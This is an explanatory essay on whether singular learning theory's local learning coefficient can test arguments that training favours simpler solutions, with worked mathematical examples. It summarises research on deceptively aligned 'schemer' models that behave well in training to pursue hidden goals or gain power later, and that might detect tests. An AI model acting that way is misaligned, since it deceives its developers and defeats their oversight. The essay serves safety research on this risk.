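# Testing claims about which neural network solutions are simpler with the local learning coefficient

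## Safety arguments that one trained solution is simpler than another

The local learning coefficient measures how much the weights of a trained neural network can change without making the network worse at its training task. It comes from singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics, and researchers use it to measure how complex a trained network is. It is relevant to AI safety because several well-known arguments are based on the claim that many different networks would do well in training, and that training tends to produce the simpler ones, which may not be the safe ones. People have debated such claims for years, mostly without measurements.

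### Two rules that fit the same data

A neural network turns an input into an output using many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Training starts from random values and changes them in small steps. At each step an algorithm, usually a form of stochastic gradient descent (SGD), computes the network's error, or loss, on a batch of examples and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces it. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the parameters at one moment in training. We can picture the loss as the height of a landscape in which each location is one setting of the parameters. Training moves downhill on this loss landscape.

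Training can reach more than one solution that fits the data. Hubinger (2022), in *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, the transcript of a talk, gives an example that he credits to the researcher Ajeya Cotra. A network learns to sort pictures into two classes. Every picture in one class shows a blue shape of one form, and every picture in the other shows a red shape of a different form. The network can classify every training picture correctly by colour or by form, so the training loss does not distinguish the two solutions. Swapping the colours shows which one the network learned, and Hubinger reports that it is consistently colour.

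Each rule here is a solution, meaning a region of parameters with low loss that computes a particular function. The inductive bias of training is its tendency to reach one solution rather than another that fits the data equally well. With coloured shapes, anyone can swap the colours to see which rule the network learned. The safety arguments concern pairs of solutions for which the equivalent test may come too late, or may fail because one of the two would detect it.

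### Aligned and deceptive models

Hubinger replaces form and colour with an aligned model and a deceptively aligned one. The aligned model does well in training because it has the goal its developers intended. The deceptively aligned model has some other long-term goal, and does well because it has worked out that behaving as the developers want now will let it pursue that goal later. Both give the same outputs throughout training, so only the inductive bias determines which one the developers get.

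To compare the aligned and deceptive models, Hubinger divides each into a picture of the world, a procedure for making plans, and an objective. Both need an equally good picture of the world and an equally good planner, so any difference in simplicity has to lie in the objective. A model is simpler in this sense if the algorithm in its weights can be specified with shorter code. An aligned model must contain either everything the developers want or a reliable pointer to it, and the code for this gets longer as their aims become more intricate. A deceptive model can have the shortest possible long-term goal (Hubinger suggests gold coins or paperclips) and derive the right behaviour by reasoning each time it runs. If the intended objective is complicated enough, the deceptive model has the shorter code.

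The extra reasoning also makes the deceptive model slower, so a training process biased towards fast computation would disfavour it. Hubinger finds only a little hope in this. He cites an experiment on translation models in which the smallest networks that could fit the training data did worst on new data, and concludes that a strong bias towards speed would produce models that generalise badly.

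The argument so far assumes that training reaches much the same solution whatever path it takes. Hubinger leans slightly towards that view, but he also considers the case where chance events early in training lead different runs to different solutions. In that case, the length of a solution's code hardly matters, and the outcome depends on how many changes separate the present network from the solution and how much each change improves performance. He expects training to favour deception here too, because turning a rough early goal into a long-term one takes a small change and improves performance a lot. But a solution can be easy to reach and require long code, or the reverse, so evidence for one version of the argument is not evidence for the other.

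The code-length version of the argument could fail if repeated training runs reach different solutions, or if the intended objective takes hardly more code than the simplest long-term goal. Hubinger allows that the second could be true of a model that only has to predict text. The conclusion depends on the size of the gap in code length, which he expresses in bits but had no estimate for. If the aligned model needs 10 more bits, a modest change to training might make up the difference, but if it needs 10,000 more, developers may have to rebuild the training process.

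*Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023), a report from the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, discusses schemers, which are deceptive models that do well in training as part of a plan to gain power later. Before making any estimates, it distinguishes several meanings of "simple". Re-writing simplicity, which is Hubinger's notion, is measured by the length of the program if someone rewrote the network's algorithm in a language such as Python, so it depends on the language chosen. Parameter simplicity is measured by the number of parameters the network uses to encode the algorithm. Carlsmith often uses this meaning because parameters are a resource that training has to allocate. He also warns against trivial simplicity, in which "simpler" just means "more probable to begin with". Training then favours simple solutions by definition, so the claim that it does has no predictive value.

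Carlsmith supposes that a model has a trillion parameters, uses at most 1% of them for concepts as complex as honesty, and represents at least 10,000 such concepts. Honesty then takes up at most about a million parameters on average, a millionth of the whole. A schemer would save less than that, because it still has to understand honesty and reward in order to play along with training. It saves only the difference between pointing its planner at one concept and pointing it at another. If the model holds 2^50 concepts, an average pointer needs no more than 50 bits. At one parameter per bit, the schemer's advantage is at most about 50 parameters, or one twenty-billionth of the model. Carlsmith expects the details to be tricky and does not much trust the picture of "pointers" behind the calculation. Still, he concludes that the advantage is probably real and probably tiny, and he guesses that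 the extra reasoning a schemer has to do outweighs it.

He also argues that if training selected very hard for simple goals, and the path it took did not matter, schemers should end up with the simplest long-term goal available, even if it had nothing to do with their training. This could be tested. His example is a model trained to collect gold coins that comes to care about maximising hydrogen, which he doubts would happen. If schemers' goals instead stayed close to what was salient in training, that would be evidence against such a strong simplicity bias, unless salience itself makes a goal simpler to encode. In that case, salience would make the intended goal simpler to encode too.

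### Counting solutions

Much of the worry about schemers rests instead on counting arguments. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) defines a counting argument as one that starts from a space with many more Xs than Ys and concludes that, without a strong reason to expect a Y, one should expect an X. In Carlsmith's version, the Xs are schemers. Almost any long-term goal could motivate a model to play along in training, while only a few specific goals make a non-schemer do well there, so there are "more" schemers that get high reward.

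Carlsmith does not trust the direct inference that schemers are more likely because more goals would lead to scheming, since it treats training as if it drew models at random with equal chances. He compares it to predicting where a man will eat without knowing his taste in food. There may be ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, but if he prefers Mexican food he will still choose it. Even a huge imbalance need not matter. If there were 2^100 schemer-like goals for every other goal, and each step of gradient descent could halve the number of remaining candidates, 100 steps would overcome the imbalance. He finds a looser version of the argument more convincing, though he calls it hazy and unprincipled. His reasoning is that there seem to be lots of ways to end up with a schemer, so the possibility deserves real weight until someone explains why training would avoid it. He puts the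 overall probability of scheming at about 25% for a goal-directed model that understands its own situation and was trained with standard methods.

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, answered with a parody argument that training should produce networks that merely memorise their training data. Such networks can do anything on new data, while networks that generalise must do something specific, so there are "more" memorisers. Their example is a network that learned four-digit addition from 992 examples. The number of functions that fit those examples and differ elsewhere has more than 430 million digits, and almost none of these functions gets even half of the remaining sums right, yet the network learned to generalise. Training can reach bad solutions, so inaccessibility does not explain why ordinary training finds good ones. Belrose and Pope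 cite work by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who deliberately trained classifiers to fit the training set and fail elsewhere. These scored below 53% on new data, where chance is 50%, and many lay close in parameter space to the network that ordinary training found, which scored 98.5%.

They argue that counting arguments depend on the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to every outcome when nothing favours any of them. The answer then depends on how the outcomes are divided up. If the only outcomes are "it happens" and "it doesn't", every event has a probability of one half. They make a similar objection to the simplicity argument. If "simple" means short in a language that gives short codes to likely hypotheses, then in their words "simplicity is simply another word for likelihood". If it refers to the actual biases of neural networks, they think the evidence is against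 scheming. For instance, networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change little, whereas a schemer has to change its behaviour sharply in response to a subtle cue. They put the chance that scheming emerges spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

The most useful reply came in the comments under the essay. The parody counts functions, but training moves through parameters, and a simple function corresponds to many more parameter settings than a complicated one because a short specification leaves the remaining bits free to take any value. Counting parameter settings therefore correctly predicts that networks generalise. On this view counting and simplicity are the same argument, and "simpler" means "fills a larger volume of parameter space". A sceptic in the same thread asked what counting adds once simplicity determines the weight given to each function.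 That objection seems fair, since the argument depends entirely on those weights, which still have to be worked out.

Carlsmith granted that his reasoning would have given memorisation substantial weight before anyone had looked at the evidence, and he did not think this unreasonable. For him, the interesting question was which property of training explains why networks generalise. A bias towards simplicity is an obvious candidate, but it leaves open whether schemers are the simpler solutions. The parody seriously weakens a count that treats every function as equally likely, but it does not show which of two particular solutions takes up more parameter space.

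### When the simpler solution is also less accurate

In the arguments so far, both solutions fit the training data equally well. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) drop that condition in *You Are What You Eat*. They suppose that developers have specified what they want perfectly, so that the aligned solution has the lowest loss, and ask whether training could still settle on a different one. They worry that it could, because a long list of rules, exceptions and moral distinctions may have a crude approximation that is right on most inputs and needs far fewer effective parameters.

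The argument borrows a result from Bayesian statistics, where one starts with a spread of probability over all parameter settings and updates it on n training examples. Each region of parameters then has a cost of roughly n × loss + λ × log n, and the region with the lower cost holds more of the probability. Here λ is the local learning coefficient, lower for simpler solutions. The loss term grows in proportion to the data and the simplicity term only with its logarithm, so accuracy wins in the end. Before that, the shortcut has the advantage for as long as

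n / log n < (difference in λ) / (difference in loss).

In a hypothetical case where the aligned solution has a λ higher by 100 and a loss lower by 0.01 per example, the shortcut has the higher posterior probability until n reaches about 117,000.

"Simpler" now has a definite mathematical meaning, so the argument can fail at specific points. The aligned solution might have the same λ as the shortcut, or a lower one. The difference in loss might be so large that the shortcut's advantage ends almost at once. Or SGD might not behave like Bayesian updating. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues acknowledge that the parameters SGD finds need not be the most probable ones. To support the parallel between SGD and Bayesian updating, they cite an experiment by Carroll and colleagues on small transformers, the type of network behind language models. During training, these approached a solution with a lower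 estimated λ before moving to one with a higher estimate and lower loss. The simpler solution generalised, while the more complex one had memorised its training tasks, so a low λ is not in itself a sign of danger. The argument also needs the premise that for human values the simple approximation is the bad one. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues give reasons for this premise but no measurement.

They also respond to the objection that alignment has done well enough without this kind of theory. They compare the situation to that of steam engines, which tinkerers built before anyone understood thermodynamics, and which began to kill people as engineers pushed them to higher pressures. They answer those who think such understanding is out of reach by pointing out that interpretability research has already found readable structure inside large language models, though they concede that the degree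 of understanding needed for safety may be intractable.

### Simplicity as evidence in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a given setting. The British nuclear industry formally adopted the method in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). Anthropic and Google DeepMind now both include safety cases in their safety frameworks. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl et al., 2024) lists four components: evidence, an argument that explains why the evidence is relevant and sufficient, an objective stated as an outcome, and a scope that sets the conditions under which the argument holds.

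In a safety case, a developer might argue that its training method is unlikely to produce a deceptive model because the honest solution is simpler, and a critic might argue the opposite. The question belongs in a safety case because behavioural tests cannot settle it when both solutions behave alike under test. Feakins and colleagues fault existing AI safety cases for relying on checks made just before release and neglecting decisions made during development, when inductive bias has its effect. They work through deceptive alignment as one of two example hazards, using a standard notation in which each item of evidence must refer to data or results rather than to another claim.

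By that standard, an unmeasured claim about simplicity is a premise that still lacks evidence. Its scope is also unclear, because it is not tied to a particular architecture, dataset or training run. Qualitative reasoning is accepted in safety cases, as Feakins and colleagues note. But here careful people have started from much the same considerations and reached estimates of 25% and 0.1%. Although the two figures do not condition on quite the same things, a regulator could do little with a premise that allows such different estimates.

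A better measure would define "simpler" in one way that does not depend on a choice of programming language. We would also need to be able to estimate it from the weights of a real checkpoint, because the models in dispute are far too large to analyze by hand. Finally, it would have to be connected to what training selects, since a network can be simple in some respect that SGD ignores. The local learning coefficient is a candidate because it is precisely defined in terms of parameter volume and a theorem connects it to Bayesian preference, but it may or may not also track the code length in Hubinger's argument.

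## What the local learning coefficient measures

Suppose training has stopped at a checkpoint w* where no small change to the weights lowers the loss. Some nearby settings of the weights have a loss almost as low. The local learning coefficient (LLC) is the rate at which the set of such settings shrinks as the allowed increase in loss gets smaller. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, adapted it from a quantity that the statistician Sumio Watanabe had defined for a whole model.

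### The volume law

The definition starts with a ball around w*, small enough that no point in it has a lower loss than w* itself. For a tolerance ε, let V(ε) be the volume of the points in the ball whose loss is less than ε above the loss at w*. As ε shrinks towards zero,

V(ε) ≈ c × ε^λ × (−log ε)^(m−1).

The exponent λ is the LLC, a positive rational number. The multiplicity m is a positive whole number, and c is a positive constant that depends on details such as the size of the ball. When m is 1, the logarithm drops out, and multiplying the tolerance by a factor a multiplies the volume by a^λ. Making the tolerance 100 times stricter leaves a tenth of the volume at λ = 1/2 and one part in 10^100 at λ = 50. A lower λ therefore means there is more room to move the weights without raising the loss much, which researchers call degeneracy.

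Lau and colleagues also express λ as an amount of information. Halving an already small ε adds about λ bits to the number needed to pick out the low-loss region from the rest of the ball. These bits measure how precisely the weights have to be set, whereas Hubinger's argument about deceptive models is about bits of program length. The two might turn out to be related.

### Four losses worked by hand

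The simplest example has one parameter, u, and the loss u². The loss is below ε when u lies between −√ε and √ε. That interval has length 2√ε, so λ = 1/2 and m = 1.

The loss (u + v)² has two parameters but depends only on their sum, so the low-loss settings form a strip along the line u + v = 0. The strip is √(2ε) wide, and its length depends on the ball and does not shrink with ε. Its area is therefore proportional to ε^(1/2), and λ is 1/2 again. The second parameter does not increase λ because u can rise while v falls by the same amount without changing the loss.

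The loss u⁴ stays below ε when u lies between −ε^(1/4) and ε^(1/4). This interval has length 2ε^(1/4), so λ = 1/4. The loss is still zero only at u = 0, but it is much flatter around that point than a parabola.

The loss u²v² is zero on both axes, so its best settings form a cross. It is easiest to measure the area in a square where u and v both run from −1 to 1. The loss is below ε when the product of u and v, ignoring signs, is below √ε. In the quadrant where both are positive, v can take any value as long as u is below √ε, which contributes an area of √ε. For larger u, v has to stay below √ε/u, and integrating this from u = √ε to u = 1 gives ½√ε × (−log ε). The four quadrants together have the area

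V(ε) = 4√ε + 2√ε × (−log ε).

The second term dominates when ε is small, so λ = 1/2 and m = 2. The logarithm comes from the crossing point. Around any other point on the cross, a small ball contains a single straight strip and m is 1.

Because of the logarithm, this area shrinks by a factor of 5.9 when ε falls from 0.01 to 0.0001, whereas a pure square-root law would give 10. Fitting a plain power law to those two measurements would give an exponent of about 0.39, which would make the point seem more degenerate than it is.

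A common shortcut estimates λ from the curvature of the loss, but it can miss increases in the loss beyond second order. The matrix of second derivatives of the loss, or Hessian, has one eigenvalue for each of d perpendicular directions, and a zero eigenvalue means the loss is flat to second order in that direction. The shortcut takes half the number of nonzero eigenvalues (the rank of the matrix). This works for u², and for (u + v)², whose Hessian has eigenvalues 4 and 0. But the second derivative of u⁴ is 12u², which is zero at the origin, and the entries of the Hessian of u²v² are 2v², 4uv and 2u², which are also zero there. The shortcut gives λ = 0 in both cases, which would mean that the low-loss volume never shrinks.

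| Loss | V(ε), leading term | λ | m | Half the rank of the Hessian at the origin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u² | 2ε^(1/2) | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| (u + v)² | constant × ε^(1/2) | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| u⁴ | 2ε^(1/4) | 1/4 | 1 | 0 |
| u²v² | 2ε^(1/2) × (−log ε) | 1/2 | 2 | 0 |

No formula that uses only the Hessian can determine λ. Lau and colleagues give the example u²v⁴, which has a zero Hessian at the origin, as u²v² does, but has λ = 1/4 instead of 1/2. The Hessian does limit λ to a range. Each direction with positive curvature contributes exactly 1/2. The remaining directions contribute between 0, if the loss is perfectly flat along them, and an average of 1/4 each, because a smooth loss that is flat to second order at a minimum rises no faster than a fourth power. For a million parameters and a Hessian of rank 100,000, λ could be anywhere from 50,000 to 275,000.

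### What resolution of singularities guarantees

Watanabe's key step was to apply resolution of singularities, a theorem Heisuke Hironaka proved in 1964, to losses that are not already products of powers, such as those of real networks. The theorem applies to analytic functions, which equal their own Taylor series near each point. For any analytic loss, it guarantees a change of coordinates after which the excess loss is, within each patch, a product of even powers of single coordinates, as u²v² already is. The change of coordinates rescales volume by a factor that is also a product of powers, apart from a positive multiplier that does not affect the exponent.

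Watanabe (2022) explains in *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics* how the exponent can then be read off. A coordinate that appears in the loss with power 2k and in the volume factor with power h has the ratio (h + 1)/(2k). The smallest ratio over all coordinates and patches is λ, and m is the largest number of coordinates in one patch that share it. The coordinates of u²v² don't need changing, so k = 1 and h = 0 for both. Both ratios are 1/2, so λ = 1/2 and m = 2. For u² + v², writing v as u × s turns the loss into u²(1 + s²) and introduces a volume factor of |u|, so the ratio for u is (1 + 1)/2 = 1. This agrees with direct measurement, since the low-loss region is a disc of area πε.

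The theorem implies that the volume law holds however complicated the set of best parameters is, and that λ is a rational number that does not depend on which valid change of coordinates is used. Many papers call λ by its name in algebraic geometry, the real log canonical threshold (RLCT).

Finding the coordinates is impractical for the loss landscapes of typical networks, as *Dead Directions* (2026) notes, so researchers have to estimate λ. The theorem also does not strictly cover networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise. In *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good*, Murfet, Wei and colleagues (2020) give a one-parameter ReLU example whose loss has two continuous derivatives but not three. They doubt that this matters much, because smooth units that closely approximate ReLUs gave them similar estimates.

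### Regular and singular models

A statistical model is regular if different parameter settings always give different predictions and its Fisher information matrix has no zero eigenvalues. The Fisher information describes, to leading order, how fast the predictions change as the parameters move. Linear regression on inputs that vary independently is regular. Near its best setting, the loss of a regular model is a sum of d squares with positive coefficients, where d is the number of parameters. The low-loss region is therefore an ellipsoid whose d axes have lengths proportional to √ε, so its volume is proportional to ε^(d/2). This gives λ = d/2 and m = 1, and the curvatures affect only the constant c. Since λ depends only on the number of parameters in a regular model, we can't use it to rank one solution as simpler than another.

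All other models are singular (some writers say "strictly singular"). Their λ is at most d/2. The slope of a smooth loss is zero at a minimum, so near the minimum the loss rises no faster than some multiple of the squared distance. The low-loss region therefore contains a ball with a radius proportional to √ε, and its volume shrinks no faster than ε^(d/2). If the Hessian has any zero eigenvalue, λ is below d/2.

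Neural networks are singular for several reasons, and two of the worked examples are simple cases of these. In one, a network with a single hidden unit and no nonlinearity multiplies its input by b and then by a. If the correct output is always zero, the loss is proportional to a²b². When the outgoing weight a is zero, the unit is dead and b can take any value without changing the loss. In the other, two hidden units have identical incoming weights. With those held fixed, the output depends only on the sum of the two outgoing weights, so an increase in one can cancel a decrease in the other, and the loss has the form (u + v)².

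Swapping two hidden units, along with all their connections, leaves the function unchanged, so the network is singular by definition. But the swapped copy is usually far from w* in parameter space, so it does not affect the volume near w*. The swap affects λ only where the two units become identical and the copies coincide.

ReLU networks have a further symmetry, in which doubling a hidden unit's incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weights leaves the function unchanged. Murfet and colleagues prove that this symmetry alone makes the Fisher matrix of a ReLU network degenerate at every setting with at least one nonzero weight or bias in a hidden unit. Several older measures of simplicity divide by the determinant of the Hessian, and this step is therefore never valid for such a network at a setting that fits the data exactly.

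*Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (Kurumadani, 2026) shows how far λ can fall below d/2. Consider a network with one input, one output and ten hidden units that use the tanh function, and suppose that the correct output is always zero. It has 20 weights, so a regular model of the same size would have λ = 10. Kurumadani's bound depends on the number of input weights, here ten, and the orders of the nonzero derivatives of tanh at zero, which are 1, 3, 5, 7 and so on. The first three orders add up to 9, and the remaining 1 is a seventh of the next order, which gives a count of 3 1/7. Half of this count, 11/7 or about 1.57, is the upper bound on λ. With a single input, the bound agrees with exact values that other researchers had calculated, but with more inputs the true coefficient can be lower.

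Counting directions sometimes gives the right value of λ. For networks with polynomial activation functions, *A note on the learning coefficient of exceptional singularities* (Graziani, 2026) identifies a class of points where λ is half the difference between the number of parameters and the dimension of the architecture's symmetries. At these points, the symmetries account for all of the degeneracy that affects λ. The tanh example has much more degeneracy than its symmetries account for, because its ten spare units can cancel one another in many ways.

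### The rescaling objection

Researchers have long suspected that flat minima generalise better than sharp ones. In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) showed that the usual measures of flatness could not support this. They used the same ReLU symmetry, multiplying the weights into a layer by a positive number α and dividing the weights out of it by α. The network still computes the same function, so it generalises exactly as before, but its Hessian changes, and a suitable α can make the largest curvature arbitrarily large. They also showed that measuring the volume of the entire connected region of low loss does not help, because for a ReLU network with one hidden layer that volume is infinite around every nontrivial minimum.

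For example, suppose a model has two weights, a and b, and its loss is (ab − 1)², which is zero whenever ab = 1. The largest eigenvalue of the Hessian is 4 at a = b = 1 and about 200 at a = 10, b = 0.1, so the second solution is about fifty times sharper by the curvature measure, although the function is the same. But near both points, the region with loss below ε is a thin strip around a smooth curve, with a width proportional to √ε, so λ = 1/2 at both.

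Lau and colleagues prove in general that the LLC does not change under any smooth change of variables that has a smooth inverse and leaves the loss at corresponding points the same. Within a small enough region, such a change multiplies volumes by a factor that stays between two positive constants. The new V(ε) therefore lies between two positive constant multiples of the old one, so c can change but λ and m cannot. Rescaling a layer by α is a change of this kind. So is rescaling each neuron by its own factor, which *Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization* (2021) describes as an unsolved problem for flatness measures that had been adjusted to handle simpler rescalings. The infinite volume is not a problem either, because the LLC is defined using only the volume inside a ball.

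The argument relies on ε going to zero. At any fixed tolerance, V(ε) depends on the scale of the weights, so an estimate made at a finite tolerance may too. The result answers the objection that λ is arbitrary, which has to be settled before asking what λ predicts, but it leaves open whether a low λ makes a network generalise well.

### Architecture, data and loss

The LLC (λ) depends on the data, even when the weights and the function they compute stay the same. Consider a model that predicts u × x₁ + v × x₂ from two inputs, where the correct answer is always zero, and take the solution u = v = 0. If the inputs vary independently, the squared error behaves like u² + v² and λ = 1. If x₂ is always zero in the data, v has no effect and λ = 1/2. If the two inputs are always equal, the squared error is proportional to (u + v)² and λ is again 1/2.

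λ also depends on the choice of loss. For a one-parameter model that predicts u × x, squared error gives u² and λ = 1/2, but penalising the fourth power of the error gives u⁴ and λ = 1/4. Weighting the parameters by a prior distribution when measuring volume doesn't change λ, as long as the prior is positive and smooth near w*. Watanabe points out that Jeffreys' prior fails this condition because it is zero at singularities, and that it yields λ of at least d/2 even in singular models.

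For a fixed architecture and loss, a simpler target should give a lower λ because it leaves more units unused. The reply to Belrose and Pope uses the same idea, that a short specification leaves the remaining bits free. Murfet and colleagues tested for this effect in a network with five hidden ReLU units and 21 parameters. For targets built from three, four and five such units, they obtained estimates of 0.526, 0.540 and 0.555. The order is as predicted, but this is weak evidence. The differences are smaller than most of the reported standard deviations, which are between 0.02 and 0.03 in all cases but one. The values also look far too low. With a five-unit target, each of the five outgoing weights changes the function independently, so the Hessian has rank at least 5 and λ must be at least 2.5.

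The LLC's dependence on architecture bears most directly on the safety arguments. Partly in answer to criticism from Joar Skalse, Lau and colleagues construct a model with one weight w between 0 and 1. Its output is w⁸ times a simple function plus (1 − w⁸) times a complicated one, such as a random lookup table. The model computes the simple function at w = 1, where the loss grows with the square of the distance from that setting, so λ = 1/2. It computes the lookup table at w = 0, where the loss grows like w¹⁶, so λ = 1/16. The lookup table therefore has the lower LLC, even though it is far more complex by program length.

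Lau and colleagues acknowledge that the example is contrived. In a real network, the weights act more like the source code of an algorithm than like a dial between two ready-made functions, and the researchers think the LLC may be partly independent of the architecture for such networks. Until someone supports this conjecture, a finding that one solution has a lower LLC than another applies only to a particular architecture, dataset and loss, and comparing two checkpoints means little unless they share all three.

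### The global and the local coefficient

Watanabe's original learning coefficient describes a model, a data distribution and a prior together. It uses the whole parameter space instead of the ball, so it measures the volume around all of the best settings at once. The most degenerate of these settings determines the exponent, because the volume around it shrinks most slowly. This global coefficient is therefore the smallest of the local ones. It gives a single number for a network architecture on a task, but the safety arguments require a separate number for each of two solutions that the same network could reach.

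Lau and colleagues obtain this by treating the ball around w* as if it were the entire parameter space. They also no longer need the best parameter setting overall, which researchers rarely have, as *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) remarks. But they must choose a radius, as *Almost Bayesian* (2025) points out, and λ can depend on it. With the loss u²v⁴, for example, a small ball around u = 0, v = 1 gives λ = 1/2, because v stays close to 1 and the loss behaves like u². A ball with a radius above 1 also includes points where v is zero and the loss behaves like v⁴, so λ drops to 1/4. Lau and colleagues therefore assume that w* is at least as degenerate as any equally good point in its ball when they connect the LLC to free energy, the quantity that determines which region Bayesian updating makes most probable.

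The definition also requires w* to be a local minimum of the population loss, which is averaged over the whole data distribution rather than the training examples. A checkpoint saved partway through training usually isn't one, and the final checkpoint may not be either, since SGD can stop before it reaches a minimum and uses only a sample of the data. If the loss still decreases in some direction from w*, part of the ball has a lower loss than w* and counts as low-loss at every tolerance. V(ε) then levels off at a positive value as ε shrinks, and the volume law no longer defines a positive λ. A sampling procedure will still return a number for such a checkpoint, but the theorem can't be used to interpret it.

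## When a lower coefficient predicts that a solution is preferred

A solution with a lower local learning coefficient (LLC, λ) has more room for its weights to change without raising the loss much, but that does not by itself mean that training will find it. The theorem that connects λ to preference is about Bayesian updating. A Bayesian learner multiplies the prior probability of each setting of the weights by the probability of the training data under that setting, then rescales the results to get the posterior. The learner prefers the solution whose surrounding region holds more of the posterior.

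### The free energy of a region

Suppose the loss L(w) is the average negative log probability that a network with weights w assigns to the right answers, as it is in language model training. After n independent examples, the posterior at w is proportional to exp(−nL(w)) × φ(w), where φ is the prior. Adding this up over a region gives the region's total weight Z, and the region's free energy F is the negative logarithm of that weight:

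F = −log Z, where Z = ∫ exp(−nL(w)) φ(w) dw.

A lower F means more posterior probability, and a difference of 1 in F is a factor of e, about 2.7, in probability.

To see how F depends on n, let L* be the lowest loss in the region and K(w) the amount by which the loss at w exceeds it. The common factor exp(−nL*) contributes nL* to F. What remains inside the integral, exp(−nK(w)), is close to 1 where the excess loss is well below 1/n and close to 0 where it is many times 1/n. The integral is therefore roughly the volume of the settings whose excess loss is below 1/n. By the volume law, this is about c × n^(−λ) × (log n)^(m−1), and so

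F ≈ nL* + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + constant.

Watanabe's proof is much harder than this outline, because the volume law describes the population loss, but the training loss fluctuates randomly around it. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) applies the formula to several regions of the same model, each with its own lowest point and λ.

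The first two terms express the trade-off between accuracy and simplicity that Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues describe. Doubling the data doubles the first term. It also halves the excess loss that can go undetected, which shrinks the remaining volume by a factor of 2^λ and adds only about 0.69 × λ to F.

### A worked crossover

Suppose solution A has a loss of 0.11 and λ = 10, and solution B has a loss of 0.10 and λ = 60. With only the two leading terms, their free energies are as follows.

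| Samples n | F of A | F of B | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,192 | 1,553 | A |
| 54,500 | 6,104 | 6,104 | Tie |
| 100,000 | 11,115 | 10,691 | B |

The two solutions tie when 0.01 × n = 50 × log n, or n/log n = 5,000, which happens at about 54,500 samples. The posterior favours A below that number and B above it. The switch is abrupt, because near the tie the difference in F changes by 1 for about every 110 samples, so the odds reach several thousand to one within 1,000 samples on either side. Researchers in singular learning theory call such a switch a phase transition.

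If the two losses are exactly equal, there is no crossover, and the solution with the lower λ is increasingly preferred as the data grow. Hubinger's argument assumes this case, since his aligned and deceptive models behave identically in training. But a very small difference in loss can cancel the advantage of a lower λ. Carlsmith's upper estimate was that a schemer would save about 50 parameters. Each parameter adds at most 1/2 to λ, so the schemer's λ would be lower by at most 25. With n = one trillion examples, this gives the schemer a total advantage of at most 25 × log n, or about 691, which would be canceled if its loss were higher by 0.0000000007 per example. Applying the equal-loss case to a large model would require ruling out differences of that size.

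### What the two leading terms leave out

Chen and colleagues combine all terms smaller than λ log n into one number for each region, which they treat as constant. This number stops mattering as n goes to infinity, but it can still matter for real datasets, which are finite.

The free energy depends partly on the volume constant c. The curvature of the loss affects c but not λ. If two regions have the same λ but one is twice as wide in 144 directions, it has about e^100 times the volume, which lowers its free energy by about 100. Adding 100 to B's free energy moves the tie in the example from 54,500 samples to about 65,400, and subtracting 100 moves it to about 43,400. In a network with billions of parameters, the widths of two regions could easily differ in far more than 144 directions.

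The prior also affects the constant. A standard normal prior favours small weights, and it adds 100 to a solution's constant, relative to its rival's, if the sum of the solution's squared weights is 200 larger. Weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights, resembles such a prior, but developers usually add it to the average loss. Its total effect then grows in proportion to n, so it changes the loss term instead of the constant.

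The formula compares single regions, but a kind of solution may occupy many. N regions with the same free energy together have N times the weight of one, which lowers F by log N. Carlsmith describes a hypothetical with 2^100 schemer-like goals for every other goal. If each goal has its own region and the regions are otherwise alike, this would lower F for the schemer-like goals by about 69. Counting goals therefore affects the posterior, but only by an amount that stays fixed as the data grow. This reduction in F has the same effect as lowering λ by 6.4 at 54,500 samples, and by 2.5 at a trillion.

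Chance differences between datasets also move the crossover. The formula uses the training loss, but comparisons like the one above usually substitute the population loss. If the gap between A's loss and B's has a standard deviation of 0.1 across examples, then n times the average gap has a standard deviation of about 23 at the crossover. A deviation of that size shifts the crossover by about 2,600 samples in either direction.

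The hardest question is whether n is large enough for the volume law to hold. For the one-parameter loss u⁴ + 0.001u², λ is 1/2 because the squared term dominates close to zero. But it dominates only where the loss is below about a millionth, so until n reaches about a million, the low-loss region shrinks almost as if the squared term were absent and λ were 1/4. The theorem gives the rate in the limit of large n, and 10,000 examples are far too few for that rate to apply here.

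Vaintrob, in *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, argues that large networks may never reach that regime. In the worst case, the number of samples required grows exponentially with some power of the number of parameters. One of his examples is writing a large matrix as a product of two smaller ones. The free energy formula makes a useful prediction there if some of the matrix's singular values (the strengths of its independent components) are exactly zero and the rest are clearly larger. In the weight matrices of real networks, the singular values fall off gradually, roughly as a power law, and Vaintrob reports that the formula then mispredicts even how the free energy grows with n. His other example is a network that learns addition with remainders, where he says the leading term comes from the statistics of many neurons together rather than from a single degenerate point.

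He outlines both arguments without much of the mathematics. He also thinks that measurements based on singular learning theory can be informative even when the theorem behind them does not apply, because they still describe how the posterior behaves at the scale measured. On this view, an estimate of λ from a large network is an effective exponent at one scale, and comparing two solutions at another scale could give a different result.

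### λ as a length of description

The term λ log n also has a meaning in data compression theory. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) considers a sender who transmits n examples to a receiver. Both already know the network's architecture. Using a two-part code, the sender first transmits a description of one trained model, then the examples in a code based on that model's predictions. The redundancy of the two-part code, R, is the number of extra bits it uses compared with a code based on the true distribution of the data.

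Urdshals and colleagues prove that if the examples are independent and the network can represent their true distribution exactly, there is a two-part code with redundancy

R = λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + a bounded remainder.

Here λ is the global coefficient. Apart from the loss, these are the same terms as in the free energy.

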